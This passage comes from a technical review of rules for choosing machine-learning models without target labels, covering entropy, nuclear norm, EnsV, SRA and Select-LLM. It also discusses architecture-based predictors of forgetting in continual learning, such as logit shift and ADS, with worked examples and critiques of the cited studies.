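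If the candidate labelled the target badly, the new network should do badly on the source. The rule assumes that adaptation works about equally well in both directions, and it requires an extra training run for every candidate.

### Scores from the target predictions alone

Some rules use neither labels nor source data. The simplest picks the model whose predictions have the lowest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a prediction spreads probability over the classes. With two classes, a prediction of 0.5 and 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69, and a prediction of 1 and 0 has an entropy of zero. The rule assumes that a good model's predictions are rarely uncertain. But a model that assigns every input to the same class with certainty also has zero entropy, so the rule can pick a useless model.

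*Information maximization* therefore also rewards using all the classes. Its score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The *nuclear norm* combines the same two properties differently. It treats the predictions as a matrix with one row per input and one column per class, and sums the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the rows extend in independent directions. Dividing by the largest possible sum gives a score of at most 1.

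Suppose three models classify two photographs of cats and two of dogs.

| Model | Accuracy | Average entropy | Information maximization | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that all four are cats | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Right on all four, with confidence 0.8 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Certain, but confuses cats with dogs | 0% | 0 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Entropy ranks the perfect model last. The other two scores correctly rank it above the model that predicts only cats, but they select the model that is always wrong, for a regret of 100 points. As in the two-worlds example, no score computed only from the predictions can detect the mistake.

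Such extreme confusion is rare, and in practice the combined scores often rank models well. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 scores on large pools of image models, including 180 trained on ImageNet. The table shows the rank correlation with target accuracy for five of the scores and six of the 13 target datasets. Of the five, only ATC, the thresholding method, needs source labels.

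| Target | Average confidence | Entropy | ATC | Information maximization | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 with noise | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Tissue slides | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| DomainNet | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.84 | −0.19 | 0.88 |

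The nuclear norm never beat every other score by a wide margin on these six targets, but it was the only one of the five scores without a poor result. Information maximization failed on the wildlife photographs, where some animals are much more common than others. A good model should predict those animals more often, and the score penalizes it for doing so. Deng and colleagues made the classes uneven in a related test of accuracy estimation and found that the nuclear norm also became less reliable once the rarest class was less than 40% as common as the most common one.

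Deng and colleagues report correlations but not regret. As the six-model example showed, a rule with a correlation of 0.94 could pick the best model or one 10 points worse.

### Calibration across several training domains

If the labelled data come from several hospitals or cameras, engineers can check how each model behaves when the setting changes. In *On Calibration and Out-of-Domain Generalization* (2021), Wald, Feder and colleagues proposed looking for models that are calibrated in each training domain separately. They proved that, under certain conditions, such a model does not rely on features whose relation to the label differs between domains.

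Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of photographs of skin lesions. One model looks only at surgical ink and always reports a confidence of 0.90, but it is right 95% of the time at one hospital and 85% at the other. A second model ignores the ink, always reports 0.85, and is right 85% of the time at both. On the pooled data, both models are perfectly calibrated and the ink model is more accurate, so source validation picks the ink model. The calibration rule, which compares errors within each hospital, picks the second model, because its calibration error is zero at both hospitals while the ink model's is 0.05. In a clinic where no lesion has ink, the second model is still right 85% of the time, while the ink model's accuracy falls to 50%.

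The rule can't detect a shortcut that works equally well in every training domain. If both hospitals had used ink in the same way, the ink model would have been calibrated at both. A model that always predicts the base rate can also pass if that rate is the same in every domain, so the rule also needs a check on accuracy or log-loss.

### EnsV: the model closest to the ensemble

All the rules so far score each candidate separately, apart from the comparison at the end. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Model Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use the whole pool to judge each member. Their method, EnsV, works as follows:

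1. For each target input, average the probabilities that all the candidates give to each class.
2. Take the class with the highest average as the provisional label.
3. Choose the candidate whose answers match the provisional labels most often.

EnsV needs no source data and no further training. Hu and colleagues describe it as certified to avoid the worst model in the pool, but they prove only that the ensemble's log-loss is lower than the average log-loss of its members, and therefore lower than the worst member's. This follows because the negative logarithm is convex. For example, if two models assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct class, their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, with a mean of 1.20, while the averaged probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69.

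This is a guarantee about the ensemble's log-loss. It does not cover the ensemble's accuracy, and it does not cover the model that EnsV goes on to choose. A small pool shows the difference. Suppose five models classify five cats and five dogs, always with confidence 0.9:

- Model A calls every animal a cat, so it is right on 50%.
- Models B, C and D do the same, except that each recognises one dog, a different one in each case. They are right on 60%.
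- Model E is right on all ten.

At most two of the five models recognise any given dog, so the ensemble labels all ten animals as cats. Model A does the same. EnsV therefore chooses model A, the worst in the pool, for a regret of 50 points. The proof still holds, since the ensemble's log-loss (0.58) is lower than model A's (1.20).

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that EnsV may choose badly if most models in the pool are poor, if the pool contains just one good and one poor model, or if all the candidates are about equally good. Anyone able to run every model in the pool at prediction time could deploy the ensemble itself, which is what the guarantee covers.

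### How often each rule picks the worst model

The paper by Hu and colleagues is most useful for its comparison of EnsV with eight earlier rules. They used 12 unsupervised domain adaptation methods, mostly for classifying images. For each task, the pool usually contained seven networks trained by the same method with different values of one setting. The table shows how often each rule picked the worst network in the pool. The last column gives the average regret, in percentage points, for six adaptation methods on Office-Home. SND (soft neighborhood density) gives higher scores to models whose predictions form tight groups.

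| Rule | Same classes in source and target | Some source classes missing from target | Source data unavailable | Regret on Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 16 of 110 | 2 of 24 | not applicable | 4.5 |
| Importance-weighted validation | 15 of 110 | 3 of 24 | not applicable | 3.9 |
| DEV | 9 of 110 | 1 of 24 | not applicable | 2.3 |
| Reverse validation | 2 of 110 | 1 of 24 | not applicable | 1.0 |
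| Entropy | 15 of 131 | 7 of 24 | 16 of 17 | 2.1 |
| Information maximization | 9 of 131 | 12 of 24 | 16 of 17 | 1.9 |
| SND | 33 of 131 | 3 of 24 | 11 of 17 | 4.7 |
| EnsV | 0 of 131 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 17 | 0.4 |

A random choice among seven networks would pick the worst one in about 14% of tasks, or 16 of 110. Source validation picked the worst network at least as often, and importance weighting did so only slightly less often. One likely reason is that the setting that differs among the networks often controls how strongly they adapt to the target. The network that adapts least may have the highest source accuracy but the lowest target accuracy.

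Entropy and information maximization did much worse than chance when source data were unavailable. Most of those tasks used SHOT, an adaptation method that trains networks to make confident and varied predictions, so a score for those properties may reflect only how strongly the training encouraged them. Results were similar in a single test with a Vision Transformer adapted using BNM, which trains networks to increase the nuclear norm of their predictions. Entropy and information maximization both picked the worst network, with 28% accuracy, while EnsV picked the best, with 55%.

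The eighth earlier rule, Corr-C, picked the worst network in 80 of 131 ordinary tasks, but that figure may come from a mistake in the comparison. Corr-C measures how cleanly a model's predictions separate the classes. Hu and colleagues treat a lower value as better, but Deng and colleagues find that a closely related score ranks models well when a higher value is treated as better. On the four photographs of cats and dogs, the model that calls everything a cat has the lowest Corr-C.

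EnsV avoided the worst network in all 172 tasks. It did especially well where source and target each contained classes that the other lacked. In those tasks, its choices averaged 69% on a score that combines accuracy on familiar classes with detection of unfamiliar ones. The best of the four other rules tested averaged 34%, and the best networks averaged 73%. For one adaptation method on VisDA, EnsV's choice was four points below the best network.

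These pools suit EnsV because the networks in each share a training method and most work reasonably well. In one test with 28 candidates, Hu and colleagues started with the best network and added weaker ones step by step. EnsV's choice stayed above the pool's median. The test doesn't cover a pool in which most models make the same mistake, such as nearly all of them relying on surgical ink.

### Six models for chest X-rays

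A hospital that wants to use a public model has a pool of a different kind, made up of models from many laboratories. Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, ranked six such models on pneumonia in chest X-rays from PadChest, a collection that none of them had seen in pretraining. Their score tests whether a model separates the target images into clean groups:

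1. Sort the target images by the model's probability of pneumonia and split them into equal bins.
2. Label a whole bin "healthy", add an equal number of source images with pneumonia, and train a simple classifier on them. Test it on held-out source images.
3. Repeat with the bin labelled "pneumonia" and healthy source images added.
4. Take the difference between the two test results. If the bin contains mostly one class, one of the labels is nearly right and the difference is large. If the bin is mixed, the difference is close to zero.
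5. Combine the sizes of the differences over all bins into one score for the model.

Larrea and colleagues compared this label-free score with ranking the models by how well they separated the classes on held-out source images. They used three source collections and trained a small classifier on top of each model. The label-free score had a rank correlation of 0.94 for all three collections, while source validation had correlations of 1.00, 0.83 and 0.94.

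With six models, a correlation of 0.94 means exactly one pair of neighbours is in the wrong order. Here the pair was in the middle of the ranking, so the score still put the best model first. Source validation, with a correlation of 0.83, may also have put the best model first, so the score's higher correlation doesn't show that a hospital would have chosen a better model by using it.

The label-free score is more useful when source labels are scarce. With 50 held-out images from the smallest source collection, its average correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.71 for source validation. The evidence covers one disease and one target collection. Larrea and colleagues also adjusted the share of pneumonia cases in the target to match the source. This removed one kind of shift, and a hospital without labels could not make the same adjustment.

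### Why one fixed score per model is not enough

A leaderboard gives each model one number, whatever the target. Mohammad and Younis point out that no such number can rank models correctly for every target if their order changes between targets. Suppose model A is wrong on 5% of ordinary questions and model B on 10%. On questions where something in the image suggests the wrong answer, A's error rises by 30 points and B's by 5. If a share d of the questions is misleading, the errors in percent are

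A: 5 + 30d

B: 10 + 5d

The lines cross when the share of misleading questions, d, is 0.2. Model A is better below that share and model B is better above it, so any fixed ranking is wrong on one side. A user who always chose A would have a regret of 15 points if 80% of the questions were misleading. The argument also applies to source validation, because source validation does not use target data.

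The method that Mohammad and Younis propose, shift-reliance alignment (SRA), estimates these lines. It measures each model's ordinary error on source questions. It then edits 100 source images so that a cue suggests the wrong answer, for example by erasing a keyboard from a desk and asking whether there is a keyboard. The rise in error, compared with a control question about an unrelated absent object, is the model's *reliance* on the cue. A separate detector estimates the share of misleading questions on the unlabelled target images, corrected for false alarms and misses as in the flu clinic. The score is

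estimated error = source error + reliance × share of misleading questions

and SRA picks the model with the lowest score. It never has to run the candidates on the target. But it is not free of target labels, since Mohammad and Younis used 650 to 1,200 labelled items from each photograph collection to measure the detector's error rates.

The table shows the average regret, in percentage points, for a pool of 21 models. In the last three columns, 80% of the questions were misleading.

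| Rule | Random objects | COCO | OpenImages | Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 1.6 | 2.3 | 13.6 | 12.5 |
| Average confidence | 1.9 | 0.6 | 12.0 | 7.0 |
| Nuclear norm | 1.5 | 1.1 | 12.0 | 8.3 |
| Best of nine label-free estimators | 1.5 | 0.5 | 11.6 | 5.1 |
| Random choice | 4.3 | 3.7 | 11.1 | 8.7 |
| SRA | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

On OpenImages, choosing a model at random worked better than source validation or any of the nine label-free estimators. One of the nine used the models' majority vote, an approach similar to EnsV's. Such an approach should fail here, because many models are misled in the same way. Each of the last three columns is based on only two to four test sets, but Mohammad and Younis fixed their predictions in advance and then confirmed the result on new images. On OpenImages and Objects365 together, SRA's choice had an error of 18.8%, compared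 with 30.4% for source validation. The predicted advantage did not appear on COCO, because most models answered the misleading questions correctly.

Confidence failed most clearly when Mohammad and Younis pasted text onto images to deny that a visible object was there. The misled models still had a mean confidence of 0.86, compared with 0.94 on clean images. Selection rules based on confidence, including ATC, had an average regret of more than 40 points at the worst share of misleading questions, while SRA's stayed below 3.

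SRA works only for cues that someone has thought to measure. On photographs with handwritten stickers naming the wrong object, it correctly estimated which models the stickers would mislead, but the models' error rates on the source data did not hold even on clean copies of the photographs. SRA chose a model with an error of 16.3% when the best had 11.5%. The nuclear norm did best on the stickered photographs, and over a wider set of tests its worst results were about as good as SRA's worst.

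### Choosing for accuracy or for calibration

Nearly all these experiments measure the accuracy of the chosen model, so low regret does not show whether its confidence can be trusted. Scores based on confidence can favour poor calibration. Halving a network's temperature improves its entropy score without changing its accuracy, so the rule picks the more overconfident of the two copies. EnsV compares only each candidate's top answers with the ensemble's, but an overconfident candidate has more influence on the ensemble average.

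Source validation and importance-weighted validation can select for accuracy alone, by counting wrong answers, or for accuracy and calibration together, by measuring log-loss. However, log-loss can reject a model for miscalibration that is easy to correct. Suppose, with two classes, one model is right on 80% of inputs with confidence 0.80, and another is right on 82% with confidence 0.99. Their log-losses are 0.50 and 0.84, so selecting by log-loss favors the less accurate model. Temperature scaling would reduce the second model's log-loss to 0.47, so it makes sense to recalibrate all the candidates before comparing them. Wald and colleagues' rule is the only one here that selects directly for calibration, and it does so mainly because calibration is a sign that accuracy will hold up in new domains.

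### What a few labels buy

A few target labels can replace most of these assumptions. As with the two spam filters, the most informative labels are for inputs on which the models disagree. Suppose two binary classifiers are right on 80% and 70% of inputs and disagree on 20%. If engineers label 25 random inputs and break ties with a coin toss, they choose the better classifier 87% of the time. This rises to 99.7% if they instead label 25 inputs on which the classifiers disagree.

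In tests of SRA on OpenImages and Objects365, choosing a model by its accuracy on 650 labelled items resembling the test questions came within 0.4 points of SRA. On COCO, 100 such items were enough to beat SRA. SRA's advantage is that one labelled set for the detector can be reused for many targets from the same collection, even if their shares of misleading questions differ.

Finding useful inputs to label is harder with many candidates, and harder still when the answers are free text. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, address this with Select-LLM. It starts with an equal belief in each model being the best, then repeats three steps:

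1. For every unlabelled question, calculate how similar the models' answers are, giving more weight to pairs of models that both have a good chance of being the best.
2. Ask a person to supply the correct answer to the question with the lowest weighted similarity.
3. Multiply the belief in each model by e raised to (its score on that question / τ), and rescale the beliefs to add up to one. The constant τ controls how much one question can change them.

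Suppose there are three models, A, B and C, and similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. A question's weighted similarity is 1 if all three models agree, 0.56 if two agree, and 0.33 if all differ. Select-LLM selects the last of these. If only A is right and τ is 1, the belief in A rises from 0.33 to 0.58, and the beliefs in B and C each fall to 0.21. Among questions on which two models agree, the method now selects those where A differs from the other two (weighted similarity 0.51) before those where B or C does (0.67).

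Durmazkeser and colleagues tested Select-LLM on 23 datasets and 156 language models, using stored answers to tasks such as mathematics, summarisation and translation. They counted the labels each method needed to find the best model in all 1,000 trials. Select-LLM needed 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest alternative on every dataset. It also needed fewer labels in 68 of 69 comparisons where a model close to the best was good enough.

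Stopping early can still lead to a poor choice of model. Durmazkeser and colleagues tested Select-LLM on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With enough labels for Select-LLM to find the best model in 70% of trials, its choice in the worst 5% of trials scored at least 14.4% below the best model. With the same number of labels, that figure was between 2.0% and 2.6% for the alternatives. Once Select-LLM had enough labels to find the best model in 90% of trials, its figure fell to 0.6%. The method has no stopping rule and assumes that the labels are reliable. Durmazkeser and colleagues did not test it with human preferences or with another language model as the judge.

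## Choosing an architecture before continual training begins

The selection rules so far compare already trained models, but in continual learning, engineers may have to choose a network before continual training begins. A hospital that plans to teach a skin-lesion classifier new diagnoses every year wants a network whose confidence on the old diagnoses will stay reliable. Finding one by trial would mean training every candidate on every later task, and the data for those tasks may not exist yet. It would take much less work to use a network's *architecture* (the number, size and type of its layers) to predict how much later training will disturb it.

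### Logit shift

*Logit shift* is the average distance between a network's logits on old inputs before and after it learns a new task. If f(x) is the list of logits for an input x,

logit shift = average over old inputs x of ‖f(x) after − f(x) before‖

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose the cat-and-dog network gives a photograph the logits (2, 0) before it learns a new task and (1, 1) afterwards. The differences are −1 and 1, so this photograph contributes √2, or 1.41. The calculation needs old inputs but no labels.

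In *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) measured changes in a network's outputs because changes in its weights can be a poor guide to how the outputs change. In many networks, for example, doubling all the weights leading into a unit and halving those leading out of it leaves every output unchanged. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) goes further by defining forgetting as a change in a model's outputs on earlier data.

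If the logit shift is zero, accuracy and calibration on the old inputs have not changed. A large shift is a sign that calibration may have changed, but it does not measure by how much or in which direction. For example, moving the logits from (2, 0) to either (4, 0) or (0, 0) gives a shift of 2, but confidence rises from 0.88 to 0.98 in the first case and falls to 0.50 in the second. Moving them from (2, 0) to (5, 3) gives a larger shift of 4.24 and leaves every probability the same.

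### Learning new tasks and keeping old ones

A network that never changes has no logit shift, but it learns nothing. Researchers call the ability to learn new tasks *plasticity* and the ability to retain old ones *stability*. They often measure plasticity by *learning accuracy*, which is the accuracy on each task just after the network has trained on it, averaged across tasks. They often measure stability by *average forgetting*, which is the average drop from a task's peak accuracy to its accuracy after the final task.

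Average forgetting can make a network that learned less look better at retaining what it learned. Suppose one network's accuracy on a task falls from 95% to 65% and another's falls from 50% to 30%. The second network lost 20 points instead of 30, but it lost 40% of its original accuracy, compared with 32% for the first. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the relative drop.

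Architecture affects both how well a network learns new tasks and how much it forgets old ones, so the better choice depends on which matters more for the application. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Stability-Plasticity Trade-off in Continual Learning from an Architectural Perspective*, trained two networks with about 11 million weights each on ten tasks of ten ImageNet classes, using a replay buffer. An 18-layer ResNet averaged 86.4% accuracy on new tasks and lost 35.8 points to forgetting. A 10-layer version with wider layers averaged 83.4% and lost 33.2 points.

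### Do wider networks forget less?

The *width* of a layer is its number of units. In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2021), small networks learned handwritten digits rotated by five different angles, one angle per task. Increasing the width from 32 to 2,048 units lowered average forgetting from 36.9 to 26.7 points and raised learning accuracy from 95.5% to 96.6%. Making a convolutional network eight times as wide lowered its forgetting over 20 CIFAR-100 tasks from 37.3 to 29.4 points. Adding layers did not reduce forgetting.

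Mirzadeh and colleagues offer three main explanations for why wide networks forget less. First, a wide network's weights move less when it learns a task, which researchers call *lazy training*. Second, its gradients for different tasks are closer to perpendicular, so a step that improves the new task has less effect on the old one. Third, its gradients are sparser, with more entries close to zero, so fewer weights have to change for a new task.

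Guha and Lakshman (2024) formalized the idea of lazy training in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*. They assume that the relative distance the weights move shrinks as width^−β, and prove that the expected change in outputs has an upper bound that shrinks at the same rate and grows with the number of later tasks. On rotated digits, they measured a β of about 0.31, so doubling the width lowers the bound by 19% if nothing else in it changes. On rotated pictures of clothing, β was 0.12, so doubling the width lowers the bound by only 8%.

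They also tested much wider networks than earlier studies had. The table gives average forgetting in percentage points for networks with one hidden layer.

| Width | Rotated digits | Rotated clothing |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 37.7 | 46.0 |
| 1,024 | 32.6 | 45.3 |
| 32,768 | 26.6 | 44.3 |
| 65,536 | 26.7 | 44.6 |

Guha and Lakshman say the benefit of greater width levels off above about 1,000 units. That threshold seems too low for the digit dataset, where going from 32 to 1,024 units reduced forgetting by 5.1 points and the next 32-fold increase reduced it by another 6.0. The benefit per added unit shrank, but every doubling except the last reduced forgetting. On the clothing dataset, width made little difference at any size.

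The benefit of width also depends on how long the network trains. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) found that wider convolutional networks forgot less when they trained briefly on each task, but that this advantage disappeared when they trained to high accuracy. An earlier study, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), trained networks until they classified every training image correctly and found that width hardly mattered. Mirzadeh and colleagues, by contrast, used only five passes over each task's data. Graldi and colleagues reconcile these results by showing that width reduces forgetting only when it makes training lazier, and long training counteracts that effect. An engineer therefore can't rely on picking the widest network to reduce forgetting.

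### Architecture-driven shift

Guha and Lakshman's theorem assumes that all hidden layers have the same width, which is rarely true of networks in use. In *Architecture-Driven Shift*, Ye, Hu and Tang (2026) propose a score, ADS, that accounts for each layer's width separately. A higher ADS should go with a larger logit shift.

The derivation starts with a first-order expansion. If the weights change only a little,

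change in a logit ≈ sum over weights of (gradient of the logit with respect to the weight × change in the weight)

Training on the new task moves the weights along that task's gradients. Each layer's contribution is then at most the product of the size of the old logit's gradient, the length of the path the weights travel, and the conflict between the tasks.

The gradient's size depends on the signals that reach the layer. If each of 100 units in the previous layer sends a signal of about 1, the vector of signals has a length of about √100 = 10. With 400 units, the length is about 20. The gradient therefore grows with the square root of the previous layer's width.

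Ye and colleagues rely on measurements for the path length. They found that the distance a layer's weights move, relative to the weights' size, is roughly proportional to the previous layer's width to the power α times the layer's own width to the power β.

Conflict is the cosine of the angle between the old logit's gradient and the new task's gradient. Two random directions in a layer with 256 × 256 weights typically have a cosine of about 0.004, so in wide layers nearly all the conflict must come from the tasks themselves. Ye and colleagues found that conflict was strongest in the middle layers. They describe it by l^b × e^(−cl), where l is the layer number. For positive b and c, this expression peaks at layer b/c.

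Multiplying the three factors and adding up the hidden layers gives the score:

ADS = sum over layers l of (width of layer l − 1)^(α + 1/2) × (width of layer l)^β × l^b × e^(−cl)

The "width" of layer 0 is the number of inputs. The constants α, β, b and c come from a fit to data.

Consider two networks that read images of 784 pixels. One has a hidden layer of 256 units followed by one of 1,024, and the other has the same layers in reverse order. Let α = 0.2, β = −0.5, b = 1 and c = 0.5. For the network that starts with 256 units, the contributions are

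layer 1: 784^0.7 × 256^−0.5 × 1 × e^−0.5 = 106.2 × 0.0625 × 0.607 = 4.0

layer 2: 256^0.7 × 1,024^−0.5 × 2 × e^−1 = 48.5 × 0.0313 × 0.736 = 1.1

| Hidden layers | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | ADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256, then 1,024 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| 1,024, then 256 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 7.9 |

With these constants, an engineer seeking stability would choose the network that starts narrow. A formula based only on average width would give both networks the same value.

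### How well the score ranks networks

Ye and colleagues built 175 fully connected networks with 3 to 25 layers and widths from 256 to 4,096. Some networks had a constant width, while in others the width rose, fell or varied less regularly. Each network learned either two datasets or five tasks in sequence. The table shows the rank correlation between ADS and the measured logit shift. In the last two columns, the constants come from a different pair of datasets.

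| Training sequence | Constants from the same sequence | Constants from MNIST to Fashion-MNIST | Constants from MNIST to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to Fashion-MNIST | 0.92 | not applicable | 0.83 |
| Fashion-MNIST to MNIST | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| MNIST to CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.79 | not applicable |
| Fashion-MNIST to CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Split MNIST | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Split Fashion-MNIST | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
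| Rotated MNIST | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Rotated Fashion-MNIST | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

ADS is clearly informative when its constants come from the same sequence. At a correlation of 0.96, it orders 92% of pairs of networks correctly, and at 0.73, it orders 76% correctly. In a test on Vision Transformers of different shapes, ADS correlated at 0.93 with logit shift, compared with 0.87 for Guha and Lakshman's formula.

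Using borrowed constants is closer to what an engineer must do when choosing before the later tasks arrive. These constants often work much less well, with a correlation of 0.38 in the worst case. If some data from the new task are available, the engineer can fit the constants to those data. With 30% of the data, the average correlation over ten sequences was 0.84. But the fit was sometimes unstable. On Split Fashion-MNIST, the correlation was 0.84 with 50% of the data, 0.05 with 60% and 0.82 with 70%. An engineer could not notice such a failure without measuring the logit shifts.

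The fit also requires training several networks of different shapes before the score can rank the rest, because a single network isn't enough to estimate how logit shift depends on width and depth.

### An upper limit used as a ranking

The derivation gives an upper limit on logit shift, but Ye and colleagues then treat the shift as proportional to that limit. A network with a higher limit can have a smaller shift. Suppose the two layers of network A change a logit by +3 and −2, while those of network B change it by +2 and +2. The limit adds the sizes of the changes, giving 5 for A and 4 for B, but the actual shifts are 1 and 4. The high correlations suggest that such cancellation did not often change the ranking in these tests, though the derivation does not rule it out for other networks.

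Ye and colleagues also leave out a factor that depends on width. The measured exponents describe how far the weights move relative to their size. To get the actual distance, Ye and colleagues multiply by the overall size of the layer's weights, which they treat as constant. But with the starting weights they use, this size grows with the square root of the layer's width. A fitted β can absorb the missing factor, but then it no longer describes the path's length.

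The effect of width is also puzzling. If all hidden layers are equally wide, each one after the first contributes to the ADS in proportion to width^(α + β + 1/2). Ye and colleagues measured exponents of 0.21 and −0.49 for the relative distance in three-layer networks. With these exponents, the contributions would grow as width^0.23, although the earlier studies found that width reduces forgetting or leaves it unchanged. With the constants of the worked example, widening a two-layer network from 256 to 1,024 units per layer lowers its ADS from 6.3 to 5.0, but the same change in a five-layer network raises it from 11.2 to 11.4. Ye and colleagues state that the measured exponents are separate from the constants in the score, so the fitted constants may behave differently, but that would make the path-length explanation harder to defend.

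The first-order expansion may also fail over a long training run. Ye and colleagues assume that the terms it leaves out account for less than 20% of the variation. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tested a first-order model on language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Its predictions for small, deliberate weight changes correlated with the actual effects at 0.974 to 0.998, but five predictions of forgetting based on it failed. In the smallest language model, forgetting a single fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had used to check the first-order model.

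### From logit shift to calibration error

Ye and colleagues also used ADS to look for networks that stay calibrated. In one test, the networks learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9. The table gives the ECE in percent.

| Network | ECE |
|---|---|
| Poorly calibrated network | 31.8 |
| The same network after temperature scaling | 26.8 |
| Network chosen by ADS | 0.6 |
| Best network in the pool | 0.3 |

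Ye and colleagues conclude that preventing a loss of calibration requires choosing the right architecture, and that adjusting confidences afterwards is not enough. Their comparison is too weak to support this. They picked the first network because it was poorly calibrated, so even a random choice from the pool might have done better. Ordinary temperature scaling is also a weak baseline, since methods designed for continual learning, such as T-CIL, have removed much more of the calibration error on harder datasets.

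In another analysis, which covers all 175 networks, Ye and colleagues count a network as stable if its ECE changed by less than the median, so about half qualify. Suppose an engineer keeps the 20 networks with the lowest ADS, and 14 of them are stable. The *precision* is 14 / 20, or 70%. The *recall*, the share of all 87 stable networks that the engineer kept, is 14 / 87, or 16%. Keeping more networks raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve was between 0.61 and 0.73, depending on the tasks, compared with 0.51 for a random order.

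ADS is thus a useful but rough filter for calibration, which it predicts much less well than logit shift. This is expected if the same logit shift can raise confidence, lower it or leave it unchanged. The excellent choice on the digits may have been partly luck. In the other tests, the chosen networks beat the poorly calibrated one but did not match the best in the pool.

Temperature scaling could also change which network is best calibrated. In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) measured the ECE of 6,466 network designs trained on CIFAR-10. The rankings before and after temperature scaling were almost unrelated, as were the rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These networks learned a single task, but the results suggest that an architecture chosen for its uncorrected ECE on digits may have no advantage on other data or after recalibration.

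### Networks that barely learn

A network that hardly responds to training has a small logit shift because it has not learned the new task. Guha and Lakshman saw a related effect in deeper networks. Beyond four hidden layers, forgetting fell on three of the four datasets, but they call this drop artificial because the deep networks had learned less in the first place. The pool of 175 networks included some with 25 layers, so the same thing could have happened there.

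A low ECE doesn't show that a network can learn, since even a model that always predicts the base rate can be calibrated. Choosing by ADS alone favours stability, so an engineer also has to check that the network can learn.

### What a fair test would compare

A fair test would fix the constants before the later tasks begin, using only earlier tasks and a separate set of networks. It would then train every candidate through the whole sequence and compare the network with the lowest ADS to the best one. The regret from this choice should include accuracy on new tasks as well as accuracy and log-loss on old ones. Every candidate should get the same recalibration before ECE is measured, and ECE should be computed for each task and then averaged so that opposite errors cannot cancel.

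The test would also need simple baselines, such as a random choice, the widest network, the shallowest one and the one with the fewest weights. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of methods for predicting the accuracy of untrained networks, found that elaborate scores were not necessarily better than counting a network's parameters or operations. *CoRA-NAS* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about newer scores. The survey also found that scores correlated much less with accuracy when it compared only high-accuracy networks. For ADS, it would therefore be important to repeat the ranking among networks that learn every task well, since nobody would deploy the others.

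The hardest baseline for ADS to beat would be a short trial. Engineers could train each candidate briefly on a small sample of a new task, or on a held-out old task, and measure the logit shift directly on stored inputs. If this takes no more compute than fitting the four constants and ranks the networks as well, ADS would save no compute. ADS should help most when there are thousands of candidates and the constants fitted on a few dozen work for the rest. The test should also include large pretrained models, because engineers most want to avoid training those on every later task.
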